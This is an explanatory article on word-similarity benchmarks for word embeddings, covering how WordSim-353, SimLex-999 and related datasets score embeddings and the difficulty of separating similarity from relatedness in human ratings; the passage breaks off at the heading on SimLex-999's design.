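# Word-similarity benchmarks for word embeddings: similarity, relatedness and the validity of human ratings

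## How a word-similarity benchmark scores a word embedding

A word-similarity benchmark is a list of word pairs, each with a score for how close in meaning people find the two words. Researchers in natural language processing use these lists to test word embeddings. A word embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that represents a word, and a program usually learns it from the words that occur near that word in text. If people rate *money* and *cash* as closer in meaning than *stock* and *jaguar*, an embedding scores better when its vectors for the first pair are also closer together than those for the second.

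Researchers have argued for years about what the final number in this test means, which depends on how people produce it. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2016), in *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks*, called it the most popular test of its kind and argued that the field should stop relying on it. Other researchers have kept building larger and more careful lists of word pairs.

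### From text to vectors

A program can learn almost nothing about a word's meaning from its spelling. *Cat* is one letter away from *car* and has no letters in common with *dog*. The distributional hypothesis is the idea that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts, and that a program can therefore learn a lot about meaning from text, which is available in any quantity.

The classic argument comes from the American linguist Zellig Harris, who defined a word's distribution in *Distributional Structure* (1954) as the sum of its environments, meaning the other words it occurs with and their positions. In his example, as one collects more sentences, *oculist* and *eye-doctor* turn up in almost the same environments, apart from unusual sentences such as one explaining that an oculist is just an eye-doctor with a fancier name. *Lawyer* turns up in different environments,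 since people often mention having their eyes examined by the same oculist for twenty years but rarely say this of a lawyer. Harris concluded that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution", and that the size of one difference corresponds roughly to the size of the other.

Harris denied that the structure of a language matches a separate structure of meanings one to one, and thought that measuring a word's environments could give only an approximation. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had suggested the *oculist* pair to him, doubted that the correlation could hold up at all. Textbooks usually credit the hypothesis jointly to Harris and the British linguist J. R. Firth, who wrote "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". Brunila and LaViolette, in *What company do words keep?*, read both men closely and found that their theories of meaning differ in many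 ways.

The simplest way to turn the idea into vectors is to count how often each word occurs near certain context words. In an invented example with the context words *drink*, *morning* and *road*, *tea* occurs four times near *drink*, three times near *morning* and never near *road*, so its vector is (4, 3, 0). The vector for *coffee* is (3, 4, 0) and the vector for *lorry* is (0, 3, 4). Real systems use thousands of context words and then compress the counts to a few hundred numbers per word. Other systems don't count. The program word2vec, which appeared in 2013, for example, starts from random numbers and adjusts them as it runs through the text, so that each word's vector gets better at predicting the word's neighbours. Both methods produce similar vectors for words with similar neighbours.

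Most embeddings tested on these benchmarks are static, meaning that each word has one vector regardless of the sentence it appears in. Newer language models compute a new vector each time a word occurs. *Multi-SimLex* (Vulić, Baker and colleagues, 2020) also tested some of these models by giving them words on their own, and found them sometimes competitive with static embeddings.

### The test, step by step

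WordSim-353, long the most widely used benchmark, consists of two sets of word pairs that people with near-native English rated on a scale from 0 to 10. Thirteen people rated the first set of 153 pairs, and sixteen rated the second set of 200 (Gabrilovich, 2002, *The WordSimilarity-353 Test Collection*).

The makers then averaged the individual ratings for each pair, and this mean is the gold-standard score that later users treat as correct. The full list of 353 pairs combines the two sets, so its ranking mixes the averages of two panels that may not have used the scale in the same way.

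The third step concerns the embedding. The researcher looks up the vectors of the two words in each pair and computes the cosine of the angle between them. For vectors **a** and **b**,

$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{b}\|} = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. For *tea* and *coffee* above, the numerator is 4×3 + 3×4 + 0×0 = 24 and each vector has length 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. For *tea* and *lorry* it is 9/25 = 0.36. The cosine depends only on the vectors' directions, so if the text were twice as long and *tea* came out as (8, 6, 0), both cosines would stay the same. A cosine ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (a right angle) to −1 (opposite directions).

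Now the researcher has two numbers for every pair, on scales that have nothing to do with each other. A human 6.77 and a cosine of 0.48 are not comparable. What one can compare is order, and the usual tool for that is the Spearman correlation, written ρ. Rank the pairs from highest to lowest by human score, rank them again by cosine, and let $d_i$ be the difference between the two ranks of pair $i$. With $n$ pairs and no ties,

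$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Identical orders give 1, exactly reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give something near 0. (Where pairs tie, they share the average of the ranks they occupy, and one computes an ordinary correlation between the two columns of ranks.)

Faruqui and colleagues list five pairs from WordSim-353 with their gold-standard scores. The cosines below are invented for illustration.

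| Pair | Human score | Human rank | Invented cosine | Cosine rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| money–cash | 9.15 | 1 | 0.72 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| love–sex | 6.77 | 2 | 0.48 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| lad–brother | 4.46 | 3 | 0.55 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| development–issue | 3.97 | 4 | 0.21 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| stock–jaguar | 0.92 | 5 | 0.06 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{5 \times 24} = 1 - 0.10 = 0.90$$

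The imaginary embedding ranks *lad–brother* above *love–sex*, the reverse of the raters' order, which lowers ρ by 0.1. If it had swapped *money–cash* with *stock–jaguar* instead, the sum of squared rank differences would be 32 and ρ would be −0.60. Because the formula squares the differences, one large error lowers ρ far more than one small error.

The size of the gaps between human scores does not affect the result. *Love–sex* and *lad–brother* are 2.31 points apart. *Lad–brother* and *development–issue* are only 0.49 points apart, but swapping them would also give exactly 0.90.

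Five pairs make a very coarse test. With all 353 pairs, swapping two neighbours in the ranking changes ρ by less than a millionth, and a single pair has to drop about 270 places to lower ρ by 0.01.

### Sixty-five pairs of nouns

The procedure predates word embeddings by decades and began as a test of the distributional hypothesis. In *Contextual Correlates of Synonymy* (1965), Rubenstein and Goodenough examined whether words closer in meaning share more context. They needed a measure of closeness in meaning that did not depend on context, so they used people's judgments.

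*Semantic Similarity from Natural Language and Ontology Analysis* (Harispe, Ranwez and colleagues, 2017) describes how 51 paid undergraduates rated 65 pairs of ordinary English nouns. Each student received a shuffled deck with one pair on each card, put the cards in order by similarity of meaning, and then gave each pair a number from 0 to 4. The average rating was 0.02 for *cord–smile*, 0.04 for *noon–string*, 2.69 for *food–fruit* and 3.92 for *automobile–car*.

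Rubenstein and Goodenough found that the proportion of words common to the contexts of two nouns depends on how similar the nouns are in meaning. But similar contexts were a reliable sign only for pairs that are very similar, a limit that later users of their list seldom mention. Among less similar pairs, contexts were a poor guide to which of two pairs was closer in meaning. This is awkward for a benchmark because ρ depends on the order of all the pairs on the list, including those for which the 1965 study found the signal weak. Today's methods use far more text and better arithmetic, so the limit may not affect them as much.

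Miller and Charles (1991), in *Contextual correlates of semantic similarity*, had 38 new raters judge 30 of the 65 pairs, ten each of high, middling and low similarity. They too were studying how meaning relates to context, and they found that the more similar two nouns were, the worse people were at telling apart the contexts the nouns came from.

By the 1990s, computer scientists wanted to check programs that estimate how close two words are in meaning, and they used the human ratings from both lists to do it. The first programs tested this way mostly measured distances in WordNet, a hand-built network that links English words through relations such as "is a kind of". *Distributional Measures of Semantic Distance* (Mohammad and Hirst, 2006) reports that the best of these reached a correlation of 0.85 with the scores of the 30 pairs. Researchers later used the same test for embeddings.

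In 1965, researchers used the ratings to test whether words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. Researchers who score embeddings today mostly assume that they do, and use the ratings to decide which way of processing contexts is best.

### Why the method spread, and the main datasets

Faruqui and colleagues say the method is popular because it is fast and takes little computation, so anyone developing an embedding can try a change and see the effect at once. A laptop can compute 353 cosines in well under a second. Faruqui and colleagues add that the field had no standard way to test embeddings inside a working application, so word similarity was used as a proxy. Collecting the ratings takes more effort, but it only has to be done once, and online labour markets have made it quick. Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) recruited 500 paid raters for *SimLex-999* through Amazon's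 Mechanical Turk, and each took between 8 and 21 minutes.

The lists multiplied, usually because somebody thought the existing ones left something out. In *Better Word Representations with Recursive Neural Networks for Morphology*, Luong, Socher and Manning (2013) made a list of rare and complex words, which embeddings tended to handle badly. Gerz, Vulić and colleagues (2016) made *SimVerb-3500* because they thought verbs had received too little attention. Vulić and colleagues wanted the same pairs in many languages, and had at least ten native speakers of each language score every pair.

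| Dataset | Year | Word pairs | What raters judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| RG-65 (Rubenstein and Goodenough) | 1965 | 65 | "Similarity of meaning", 0 to 4 |
| MC-30 (Miller and Charles) | 1991 | 30, all from RG-65 | The same, under the same instructions |
| WordSim-353 | 2002 | 353 | "Similarity", on a scale from totally unrelated (0) to very closely related (10) |
| MEN | 2012 | 3,000 | Relatedness: which of two pairs is the more related |
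| Rare Words | 2013 | 2,034 | A score from 0 to 10, with no line between similarity and relatedness |
| SimLex-999 | 2014 | 999 | Similarity as opposed to relatedness, 0 to 6 |
| SimVerb-3500 | 2016 | 3,500, all verbs | Similarity |
| Multi-SimLex | 2020 | 1,888 in each of 12 languages | Similarity, 0 to 6 |

MEN's raters saw two word pairs at a time and picked the more related one, whereas raters for the other benchmarks gave scores. A pair's score in MEN is the number of times raters picked it in fifty comparisons.

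Much of the later argument starts from the last column. Similarity is likeness between the things two words stand for, as with *cup* and *mug*. Relatedness is any connection in meaning or use, as with *cup* and *coffee*. All eight datasets are commonly called word-similarity benchmarks, but their raters did not all judge the same thing.

### Reliability, validity and two kinds of evaluation

The terms reliability and validity, from measurement theory, help sort the complaints. Reliability is how consistent a measurement is when repeated, and validity is how well it measures what its users say it measures.

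The ratings in the 1965 list appear very reliable. Fifteen of the students rated 36 of the pairs again two weeks later, and their new ratings correlated with their old ones at 0.85 (Pearson's r, which compares the scores themselves instead of their ranks). Averages over many people are even more stable. *A New Set of Norms for Semantic Relatedness Measures* (Szumlanski, Gomez and Sims, 2013) collects the figures for the 30 pairs of Miller and Charles. The 1991 averages correlated with those of 1965 at r = 0.97, and two later repetitions with new raters gave 0.96 and 0.95. Agreement is easier because the pairs range from near-synonyms to unrelated words, and hardly anyone will rate *noon–string* above *automobile–car*. A list made up mostly of moderately similar pairs would be a harder test of reliability.

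Reliable ratings are not necessarily valid. Raters could give *coffee* and *cup* the same high score every year, but it would be wrong to treat that score as a measure of similarity, because the two are related rather than similar. Hill and colleagues' criteria for a good benchmark come close to requiring both reliability and validity. Untrained native speakers should be able to score the pairs consistently, and users should clearly understand what the scores measure. The pairs should also represent the full range of concepts in the language, which 65 pairs of ordinary nouns do not.

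Using the benchmark to choose between embeddings raises a second question of validity. *A Survey of Word Embeddings Evaluation Methods* (Bakarov, 2018) divides the available tests into two classes, intrinsic and extrinsic. Intrinsic evaluation examines the embeddings directly, for example by comparing them with human judgments about words, as word-similarity benchmarks do. Extrinsic evaluation feeds the embeddings into a system that performs a task, such as finding the names of people and companies in a text or deciding whether a film review is favourable, and measures how well the system does.

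Few people want an embedding just for its cosines, so an intrinsic score is mostly useful as a predictor of extrinsic ones. Vulić and colleagues expect an embedding to do worse on actual tasks the further it departs from human judgments of similarity. This is intuitive, as they say, and it can also be tested.

Treating a ρ of 0.90 as a sign of a good embedding therefore means accepting several assumptions. The raters must have judged the notion that the benchmark's users have in mind, and their average rating must reflect a real property of each pair. The chosen pairs must represent the rest of the vocabulary. Cosine must capture the information about meaning in the vectors, and rank order must be the right kind of agreement to measure. Finally, an embedding that orders word pairs as people do must also work well in the intended application. The benchmark still produces a score if one of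 these assumptions is false.

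## Similarity and relatedness, and why they are hard to separate

Hill and colleagues use two pairs of words to explain the difference between similarity and relatedness. A car and a bike are similar because both have wheels and are means of transport. A car and petrol have hardly any properties in common, but they are related because the car needs petrol to run. The difference seems obvious in these examples, but it is less obvious when people try to measure it.

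Budanitsky and Hirst, in *Evaluating WordNet-based Measures of Lexical Semantic Relatedness*, treat similarity as a special case of relatedness. A bank and a trust company are related because they are alike. *Pencil* and *paper*, *penguin* and *Antarctica*, and *rain* and *flood* are related for other reasons. Linguists have names for a few of these relations, such as part and whole or opposites, but Mohammad and Hirst note that far more have no name, such as the relation between a problem and its solution in *homeless* and *shelter*.

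Similarity and relatedness are both useful. A thesaurus compiler wants similar words. But as Budanitsky and Hirst point out, a program deciding which sense of *bank* a sentence uses gets as much help from a related word nearby, such as *money* or *river*, as from a similar one, such as *trust company*. The two are a problem for a benchmark when a pair can get a high score for either one.

### Similarity as shared features

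Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, described each object as a set of features and similarity as a matter of comparing the sets. If *A* is the set of features of object *a*, and *B* the set for object *b*, then

$$S(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A - B) - \beta f(B - A)$$

Here $A \cap B$ is the set of features the two objects share, $A - B$ the features only *a* has, and $B - A$ the features only *b* has. The function *f* measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are nonnegative weights. Tversky called this the contrast model because it weighs the features two objects share against the features that distinguish them.

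Suppose a cup is solid, hollow, holds drinks, has a handle and comes with a saucer. A mug has the first four features and thick sides. If every feature counts as 1, θ is 1 and the other two weights are 0.5, cup and mug score 4 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 3. If coffee is liquid, brown, bitter and hot, it shares no features with the cup, and the pair scores 0 − 2.5 − 2 = −4.5. The fact that people pour coffee into cups does not affect the score.

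But the outcome depends on what we treat as a feature. Tversky assumed that people's knowledge of an object includes its relations to other objects, and that they select from this knowledge whatever seems relevant to the task. If "found on the breakfast table" is a feature, coffee and cup share it, so some of their relatedness counts as similarity.

Tversky tested the model on twelve vehicles, including a bus, a sled and an elevator. One group of 48 people rated the similarity of all 66 pairs from 1 to 20, and another group of 40 had 70 seconds per vehicle to list its characteristic features. Rated similarity correlated at 0.68 with the number of features two vehicles shared and at −0.36 with the number that only one of them had. This is decent support for the model, but both items in every pair were vehicles, so the study did not test how people would rate a pair such as a car and petrol,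 which are related but belong to different categories.

Tversky's better-known result is that similarity can depend on the direction of the comparison. Two groups of 77 Israeli students rated the same 21 pairs of countries in opposite orders, so that one group judged how similar Poland is to the USSR and the other how similar the USSR is to Poland. On average, ratings were higher when the less prominent country came first. People also preferred to phrase comparisons in that order. For example, 66 out of 69 chose "North Korea is similar to China" over the reverse. Tversky's explanation is that people focus on the subject of a comparison, so its distinctive features count for more (α is greater than β). A prominent country has more distinctive features, which lower the score more when that country is the subject.

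The cosine between *Poland* and *USSR* is the same in either order, and benchmarks list one score per pair. This symmetry may do little harm in practice. The contrast model predicts no asymmetry when people judge how similar two things are to each other, which is roughly what benchmark raters do, and Tversky accepted symmetry as a useful approximation in many settings.

Another of Tversky's examples, adapted from William James, is harder to represent with vectors. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was similar to Russia in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar. If the cosine is 0.9 for Jamaica and Cuba and also 0.9 for Cuba and Russia, it must be at least 0.62 for Jamaica and Russia. People are switching between kinds of similarity, and Murphy and Medin, quoted in *Respects for Similarity*, concluded from such shifts that there is no unique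 answer to how similar two things are.

### Similarity as closeness in a taxonomy

WordNet can be used to measure similarity without asking people to list features. It arranges nouns in a hierarchy, with each entry below a broader category. A dog is a canine, a canine is a carnivore, and so on up to *entity*. On this approach, two things are similar if a category not far above them includes both.

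Wu and Palmer proposed one of the standard formulas in 1994, in work on translating English verbs into Mandarin Chinese. The documentation of Wn, a software library for WordNet and similar databases, gives it as

$$\text{sim} = \frac{2k}{i + j + 2k}$$

where *i* and *j* are the numbers of steps from the two entries up to their lowest shared category, and *k* is the number of entries on the path from that category to the top, counting both ends. The scores run from just above 0 to 1.

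For *dog* and *cat*, the lowest shared category is *carnivore*. Each word is two steps below it, *dog* through *canine* and *cat* through *feline*. The path from *carnivore* to the top has twelve entries, which are *carnivore*, *placental*, *mammal*, *vertebrate*, *chordate*, *animal*, *organism*, *living thing*, *whole*, *object*, *physical entity* and *entity*. The score is therefore (2 × 12)/(2 + 2 + 2 × 12) = 24/28, or 0.857, the value that NLTK's *Sample usage for wordnet* prints for this pair. By the same measure, according to Wn, *spatula* scores 0.8 with *utensil* and only 0.2 with *pancake*. The formula ignores how people use spatulas, as a measure of similarity alone should.

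This turns out to be close to Tversky's idea. He also gave a version of his model in which one divides instead of subtracting:

$$S(a,b) = \frac{f(A \cap B)}{f(A \cap B) + \alpha f(A - B) + \beta f(B - A)}$$

Suppose that a thing's only features are the categories on its path to the top of the hierarchy, including its own. Dog and cat then share twelve features, and each has two that the other lacks. With α and β both at one half, the result is 12/(12 + 1 + 1), which is again 0.857. With these weights, the two formulas always agree in a simple tree. The Wu–Palmer measure is therefore a feature comparison that uses only category membership, so it leaves out features that aren't in the hierarchy, such as shape or colour.

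Path length is also an uneven measure, because the links in the hierarchy span different distances in meaning. Budanitsky and Hirst point out that *rabbit ears* is much closer in meaning to *television antenna* than *white elephant* is to *possession*, though one link separates each pair. In their results, Leacock and Chodorow's formula, which also uses path length, gives *food–fruit* and *fruit–furnace* exactly the same score, although Rubenstein and Goodenough's raters gave the second pair just 0.05 out of 4, far below the first.

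Hirst and St-Onge's measure tries to capture relatedness in WordNet as well, by following links other than "is a kind of". It rates *automobile* and *cushion* as fairly close because a car has a suspension, a suspension has shock absorbers, and *cushion* is another word for a shock absorber. The human raters, who were judging similarity, gave this pair 0.97. Some chain of parts and kinds connects almost any two things, so a measure of relatedness needs a way to decide which chains matter to people.

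### Relatedness as co-occurrence, theme or free association

Researchers describe relatedness in three main ways. Hill and colleagues treat it as essentially co-occurrence, meaning that two things, or the words for them, often appear together. Many psychologists instead describe thematic relations between things that play different roles in the same event or scene. For example, a dog and a leash are both part of going for a walk, and a mouse and cheese are both part of a familiar kind of story. The third way, free association, is the easiest to quantify. Experimenters give people a cue word, ask for the first related word that comes to mind, and measure the strength of the link by the share of people who give a certain answer.

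Hill and colleagues used a collection from the University of South Florida that covers about 5,000 cue words and more than 72,000 cue-response pairs. Nearly half of the people who saw *quart* answered *milk*, and a third of those who saw *sheriff* answered *police*. Like Tversky's ratings, these numbers depend on which word comes first. People are more likely to answer *tiger* to *leopard* than *leopard* to *tiger*, perhaps simply because *tiger* is the more common word.

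Free-association instructions don't tell people what kind of connection to look for, so the responses include *dog* for *cat* and *antiperspirant* for *deodorant*. Free association therefore measures relatedness in the broad sense, and similarity is one source of it. When people respond to *salt* with *pepper*, we can't tell from the response alone whether they do so because people say the words together or because both are seasonings that come in small shakers.

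### How far the two overlap

Hill and colleagues measured the overlap by computing the Wu–Palmer score for the Florida pairs and comparing it with the strength of association. The two rankings correlated at ρ = 0.65, so more strongly associated pairs tended to be closer together in WordNet. Yet more than 10% of the pairs had a Wu–Palmer score below 0.25. These included *refrigerator–food*, *lung–disease*, *gravy–boat*, and even *wiggle–giggle*, whose main connection is their sound.

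Every pair on the list came from somebody's association, so the correlation shows how similarity varies only among related pairs. The 10% depends on how closeness is measured in WordNet. *Robbery* and *jail* score 0.100 partly because the hierarchy separates events from buildings near the top. On the other hand, Hill and colleagues used the closest senses of each pair of words, which can only raise the score, so the 10% may leave out some pairs whose ordinary senses have little in common.

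Pairs that are similar but not strongly associated are much harder to find. Hill and colleagues suggest *camel* and *dromedary*, a common word and a rare near-synonym that seldom appear together. (Such a pair is still related in Budanitsky and Hirst's broad sense, which counts similarity as a relation.) Most of the exceptions are therefore pairs that are associated but not similar. Among ordinary words, a similar pair is nearly always associated too, so a measure of relatedness will score it highly without detecting the similarity. Testing whether an embedding captures similarity therefore requires pairs like *car–petrol*, which are strongly related but should score low.

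Antonyms are the clearest example of pairs that are hard to classify even for people who accept the distinction. *Hot* and *cold* both describe temperature and both apply to soup and weather, but they differ in the one feature that each word is used to convey. In Tversky's terms, their similarity depends on how much weight that feature has. Budanitsky and Hirst call such words dissimilar but strongly related, whereas Mohammad and Hirst, in a survey from the same year, count antonyms as similar and give *dark–bright* as an example. The question cannot be settled with WordNet, which does not arrange adjectives in a hierarchy of categories. The *SimLex-999* raters, using their own judgment, gave antonyms low scores.

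*Knife* and *fork* are cohyponyms, both members of the category cutlery. Hill and colleagues gave their raters no guidance on such pairs, and they think people could reasonably judge them similar or dissimilar. Sharing such a narrow category makes the two alike, but their differences stand out to someone already thinking about cutlery. People also lay them on the table together and name them together, so a high rating could reflect relatedness as easily as similarity.

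The two accounts of similarity can give different results for a part and its whole. A wheel is not a kind of car and does not much resemble one, and Budanitsky and Hirst class *car–wheel* as related but dissimilar. But the blade of a knife is sharp, cuts and makes up most of the knife, so *blade* and *knife* are fairly similar if similarity means shared features. In a hierarchy of kinds, there is no particular reason for a thing to be near its parts.

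### Do people's minds make the distinction?

Some psychologists think that the division is unsound. They criticize an older contrast between "semantic" and "associative" pairs, which experimenters had long used to sort their materials. A pair usually counted as semantic if both words belonged to one category, and as associative if people produced one word in response to the other. The critics object that these definitions don't describe opposites, because words can have a meaningful connection without belonging to one category, and meaningful connections are also the main reason people give the free associations they do. People generally don't remember links that have no meaning. Adolescents learning arbitrary word pairs, for example, get better at it by using what they know about events and situations to connect the words.

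Experiments on priming, in which seeing one word makes it easier to recognise a connected one, have been part of this dispute. Hutchison, in *Is semantic priming due to association strength or feature overlap?*, reports that a 2000 meta-analysis by Lucas found strong evidence for priming through meaning and none for priming through association alone. Hutchison then re-examined the individual studies, because many word pairs are connected in both ways and the conclusion depends on how well each experiment separated the two kinds of connection.

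This criticism counts against using free association as a measure of relatedness without similarity, but less against the distinction that benchmark makers want. *Cup–mug* and *cup–coffee* can both be meaningful pairs, as the critics would insist, but only a cup and a mug are alike.

A more recent debate, closer to that distinction, is about whether the mind handles taxonomic relations, such as *dog–bear*, separately from thematic ones, such as *dog–leash*. According to *A Pupillometric Examination of Cognitive Control in Taxonomic and Thematic Semantic Memory*, the strongest evidence for separate systems comes from patients who have lost knowledge of one kind of relation and largely kept the other. Evidence from picture naming also supports separate systems. In *Do Taxonomic and Associative Relations Affect Word Production in the Same Way?*, people repeatedly named one of two pictures, such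 as a cow or a bear. Naming the cow was harder when the other picture was a bear than when it was an unrelated pen. When the other picture was milk, it caused no reliable interference and may have helped a little.

The rival view is that a single store of knowledge serves both relations, and a control system selects what the task requires. Jackson, Hoffman and colleagues (2015), in *The Nature and Neural Correlates of Semantic Association versus Conceptual Similarity*, compared brain activity for the two relations and found that no difference remained once they accounted for reaction time. This is a reason for caution about the naming results too, since one relation may make a task harder without having its own system. In April 2026, *Neural underpinnings of thematic and taxonomic processing in indirect semantic priming* still treated separate mechanisms as an open question.

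How much each relation matters also depends on the things compared. In a common test, people choose which of two options is more related to a target. *Co-activation of Taxonomic and Thematic Relations in Spoken Word Comprehension* summarises results showing that shared categories tend to matter more for natural objects, such as animals, and shared events more for things people handle, such as tools. If people rate word pairs in the same way, a list full of animals and a list full of tools will measure somewhat different things, even with the same instructions.

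Hill and colleagues can answer much of this by pointing out that a benchmark needs a distinction people can apply when asked, whether or not the mind has separate systems for similarity and association. They explained similarity to their raters through synonyms and contrasted it with association, and the raters applied the idea fairly consistently, giving low scores to many strongly related pairs. People can evidently apply the distinction to clear cases such as *car–petrol*, though pairs such as *knife–fork* remain difficult to judge even if the debate about separate systems is settled.

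### Why embeddings blur the two

Related words often have the same neighbours because they appear in the same sentences. For example, a program might count the five words on either side of a word as its context. In the sentence "the driver filled the car with petrol at the station", *car* then has the neighbours *driver*, *filled*, *petrol* and *station*, leaving aside small words such as *the*. *Petrol* has *driver*, *filled*, *car* and *station*. The two words share three of their four neighbours, so this sentence makes their vectors more similar, although *petrol* can't replace *car*. Similar words such as *car* and *lorry* can also get similar vectors, even if they never appear in the same sentence, and the cosine doesn't distinguish the two cases.

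Hill and colleagues tested whether relatedness lowers embeddings' accuracy on similarity by evaluating them on all of *SimLex-999* and then on only its 333 most strongly associated pairs. If it does, the correlation with human ratings (ρ) should be lower on the 333 pairs. For word2vec, ρ fell from 0.41 to 0.26, and for an older system by Collobert and Weston it fell from 0.27 to 0.07. The 333 pairs still ranged from near-synonyms (*vanish–disappear*) to pairs with very low similarity scores (*shrink–grow*), so a narrow range of human scores is unlikely to explain the drop.

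One remedy is to shrink the window. If the program counts only two words to each side, *car* and *petrol* in the sentence above share no neighbours apart from small words such as *with*. Another is to record grammatical relations, such as which verbs take a noun as their object. People drive cars and lorries, and they pump petrol and diesel, so this kind of context should group things that play the same role. Before *SimLex-999*, several researchers had reported that narrow windows and syntactic contexts favour similarity, while wide windows and plain running text favour relatedness. Hill and colleagues thought this evidence limited, since much of it came from inspecting the systems' output.

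Their tests supported the remedy based on grammar. They compared ordinary word2vec with Levy and Goldberg's version, which learns from syntactic contexts, after training both on the same text. The syntactic version scored slightly higher on all of *SimLex-999*, at 0.45 against 0.41. Its lead was larger on the 333 most associated pairs, at 0.35 against 0.26, as one would expect if grammar helps to keep relatedness out. Verbs gained the most, rising from 0.27 to 0.38. But they compared only two embeddings on one list, and even the better one was far from matching the human ranking.

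The results for window size conflict with the earlier reports. Cutting word2vec's window from ten words to two barely improved its results. For an embedding made by compressing counts, the wider window was slightly better, and clearly better on the most associated pairs, where it should have done the most harm. Hill and colleagues concluded that the best window depends on the method and on the kind of word. The way word2vec applies its window may partly explain its result. The program draws a new width at random for each word, from one to the maximum, so nearby words count more often. With a maximum of ten, about a third of the training examples still come from within two words.

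It is also risky to use the kind of context an embedding draws on to infer what it has learned. A system by Huang and colleagues takes whole documents into account, yet it scored only 0.30 on MEN, whose raters judged relatedness, well behind the other embeddings. Its scores of 0.62 on WordSim-353 and 0.10 on *SimLex-999* are therefore weak evidence that document-wide context taught it relatedness at the expense of similarity. In 2012, Turney tried to separate similarity from relatedness by building one set of vectors for each and training a classifier on both. According to Hill and colleagues, the classifier could tell whether a pair was similar, associated or both with 61% accuracy.

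Words can be close in an embedding without being similar or related. Budanitsky and Hirst cite a program by Lin that rated *captive* and *westerner* as similar because more than half of the westerners in its news articles were being held captive. Taking grammar into account does not prevent this kind of error, since Lin's method already did so.

Narrow windows and parsers should also do little to separate antonyms, because words such as *hot* and *cold* describe the same nouns in the same positions. Many of the adjectives in *SimLex-999* lie on a single scale, such as *freezing*, *cold*, *warm* and *hot*, and the adjectives did gain the least from syntactic contexts, going from 0.48 to 0.50. Yet word2vec already ordered the adjectives better than the nouns or the verbs, which Hill and colleagues had not expected.

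## How instructions and word pairs decide which notion is measured

An embedding that blurs similarity with relatedness may score high or low on a benchmark, depending on what its makers ask the raters and which word pairs they show them. The instructions for WordSim-353 mixed the two notions, and other researchers later tried to repair the benchmark, first by sorting its pairs and then by asking people about them again.

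### The instructions for WordSim-353

Reichelt (2024), in *Restore word pair similarity files*, posted a copy of the dataset that includes the instruction sheet and the individual ratings. Under the heading "Estimation of word similarity", the sheet asked raters to give each pair a similarity score from 0 to 10, but it defined 0 as "totally unrelated" and 10 as "VERY closely related". A rater who thinks coffee and a cup are nothing alike but closely connected could reasonably answer 1 or 9.

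WordSimilarity-353 (WordSim-353) seems to have been meant to measure relatedness despite its name, since Gabrilovich describes the raters' task as estimating relatedness. Many users assumed from the name that it measures similarity. Hill and colleagues found papers that call WordSim-353 or MEN a similarity dataset, and others that test embeddings on both similarity and relatedness lists without mentioning the difference.

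The average ratings often follow relatedness where it conflicts with similarity. *Cup–coffee* averages 6.58 in the posted ratings (Hill and colleagues give 6.81), above *train–car* at 6.31, although trains and cars both have wheels and windows and carry passengers. *Maradona–football* averages 8.62, above *tiger–jaguar* at 8.00, although tigers and jaguars are both big cats and a footballer is not much like a sport. An embedding that ordered these pairs by similarity would score lower as a result.

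The individual ratings suggest that people resolved the ambiguity differently. One of the thirteen people who rated these pairs gave 3 to *cup–coffee*, *bread–butter*, *computer–keyboard* and *baby–mother*, but 8 to *king–queen* and *vodka–gin*, as someone judging similarity would. Another gave all six pairs an 8 or a 9. The first rater wasn't fully consistent and also gave *bank–money* an 8. Eight of the thirteen rated *cup–coffee* above *train–car* and five rated it below, so the gold-standard scores may well average judgments of similarity with judgments of relatedness.

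The makers did clearly instruct raters to treat antonyms as similar, on the grounds that they belong to the same domain or represent features of the same concept. *Life–death* scored 7.88 and *profit–loss* scored 7.63.

### Sorting the old pairs

In *A Study on Similarity and Relatedness Using Distributional and WordNet-based Approaches* (2009), Agirre, Alfonseca and colleagues tried to separate similarity from relatedness while keeping the existing WordSim-353 ratings. Annotators sorted the word pairs into similar, related but not similar, and unrelated. The similarity subset contains the similar and unrelated pairs, and the relatedness subset contains the related but not similar pairs and the same unrelated pairs.

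In the copy that Reichelt posted, the subsets have 203 and 252 pairs. They overlap only in the unrelated pairs, so there must be about 100 unrelated pairs, about 100 similar pairs, and about 150 that are related but not similar. This last group is the largest in a list that many people have used to test similarity.

Agirre and colleagues found that some systems did relatively well on one subset and some on the other. Hill and colleagues accept this as evidence that the distinction matters, but they object that the similarity subset doesn't test for similarity. The original ratings include 8.94 for *car–automobile*, 7.35 for *tiger–cat* and 0.23 for *king–cabbage*. An embedding that detected only relatedness could put these pairs in the right order, because the similar pairs are also related and the dissimilar pair is not. The subset would need pairs like *cup–coffee* with low scores to expose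 such an embedding, but Agirre and colleagues put those pairs in the relatedness subset, where they kept their high scores.

One could require an embedding to do well on the similarity subset and badly on the relatedness subset. Hill and colleagues agree that this would rule out an embedding that captures only relatedness. It wouldn't show whether the embedding can represent a strongly related pair as dissimilar. The scores in the similarity subset also come from people who rated the pairs on a scale of relatedness.

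Better instructions alone would not have been enough. Rubenstein and Goodenough asked about "similarity of meaning" in 1965, but the low-scoring pairs on their list, such as *noon–string*, are unrelated as well as dissimilar, as Hill and colleagues point out. An embedding can therefore do well on that list too by detecting relatedness.

Some researchers instead used 80 multiple-choice questions from the TOEFL, an English test for foreign students, in which test-takers pick a word's synonym from four options. According to Hill and colleagues, these questions separate similarity from relatedness. But an option is either a synonym or not, so the test cannot show whether an embedding represents "car" as more similar to "bike" than to "boat".

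### The design of SimLex-999

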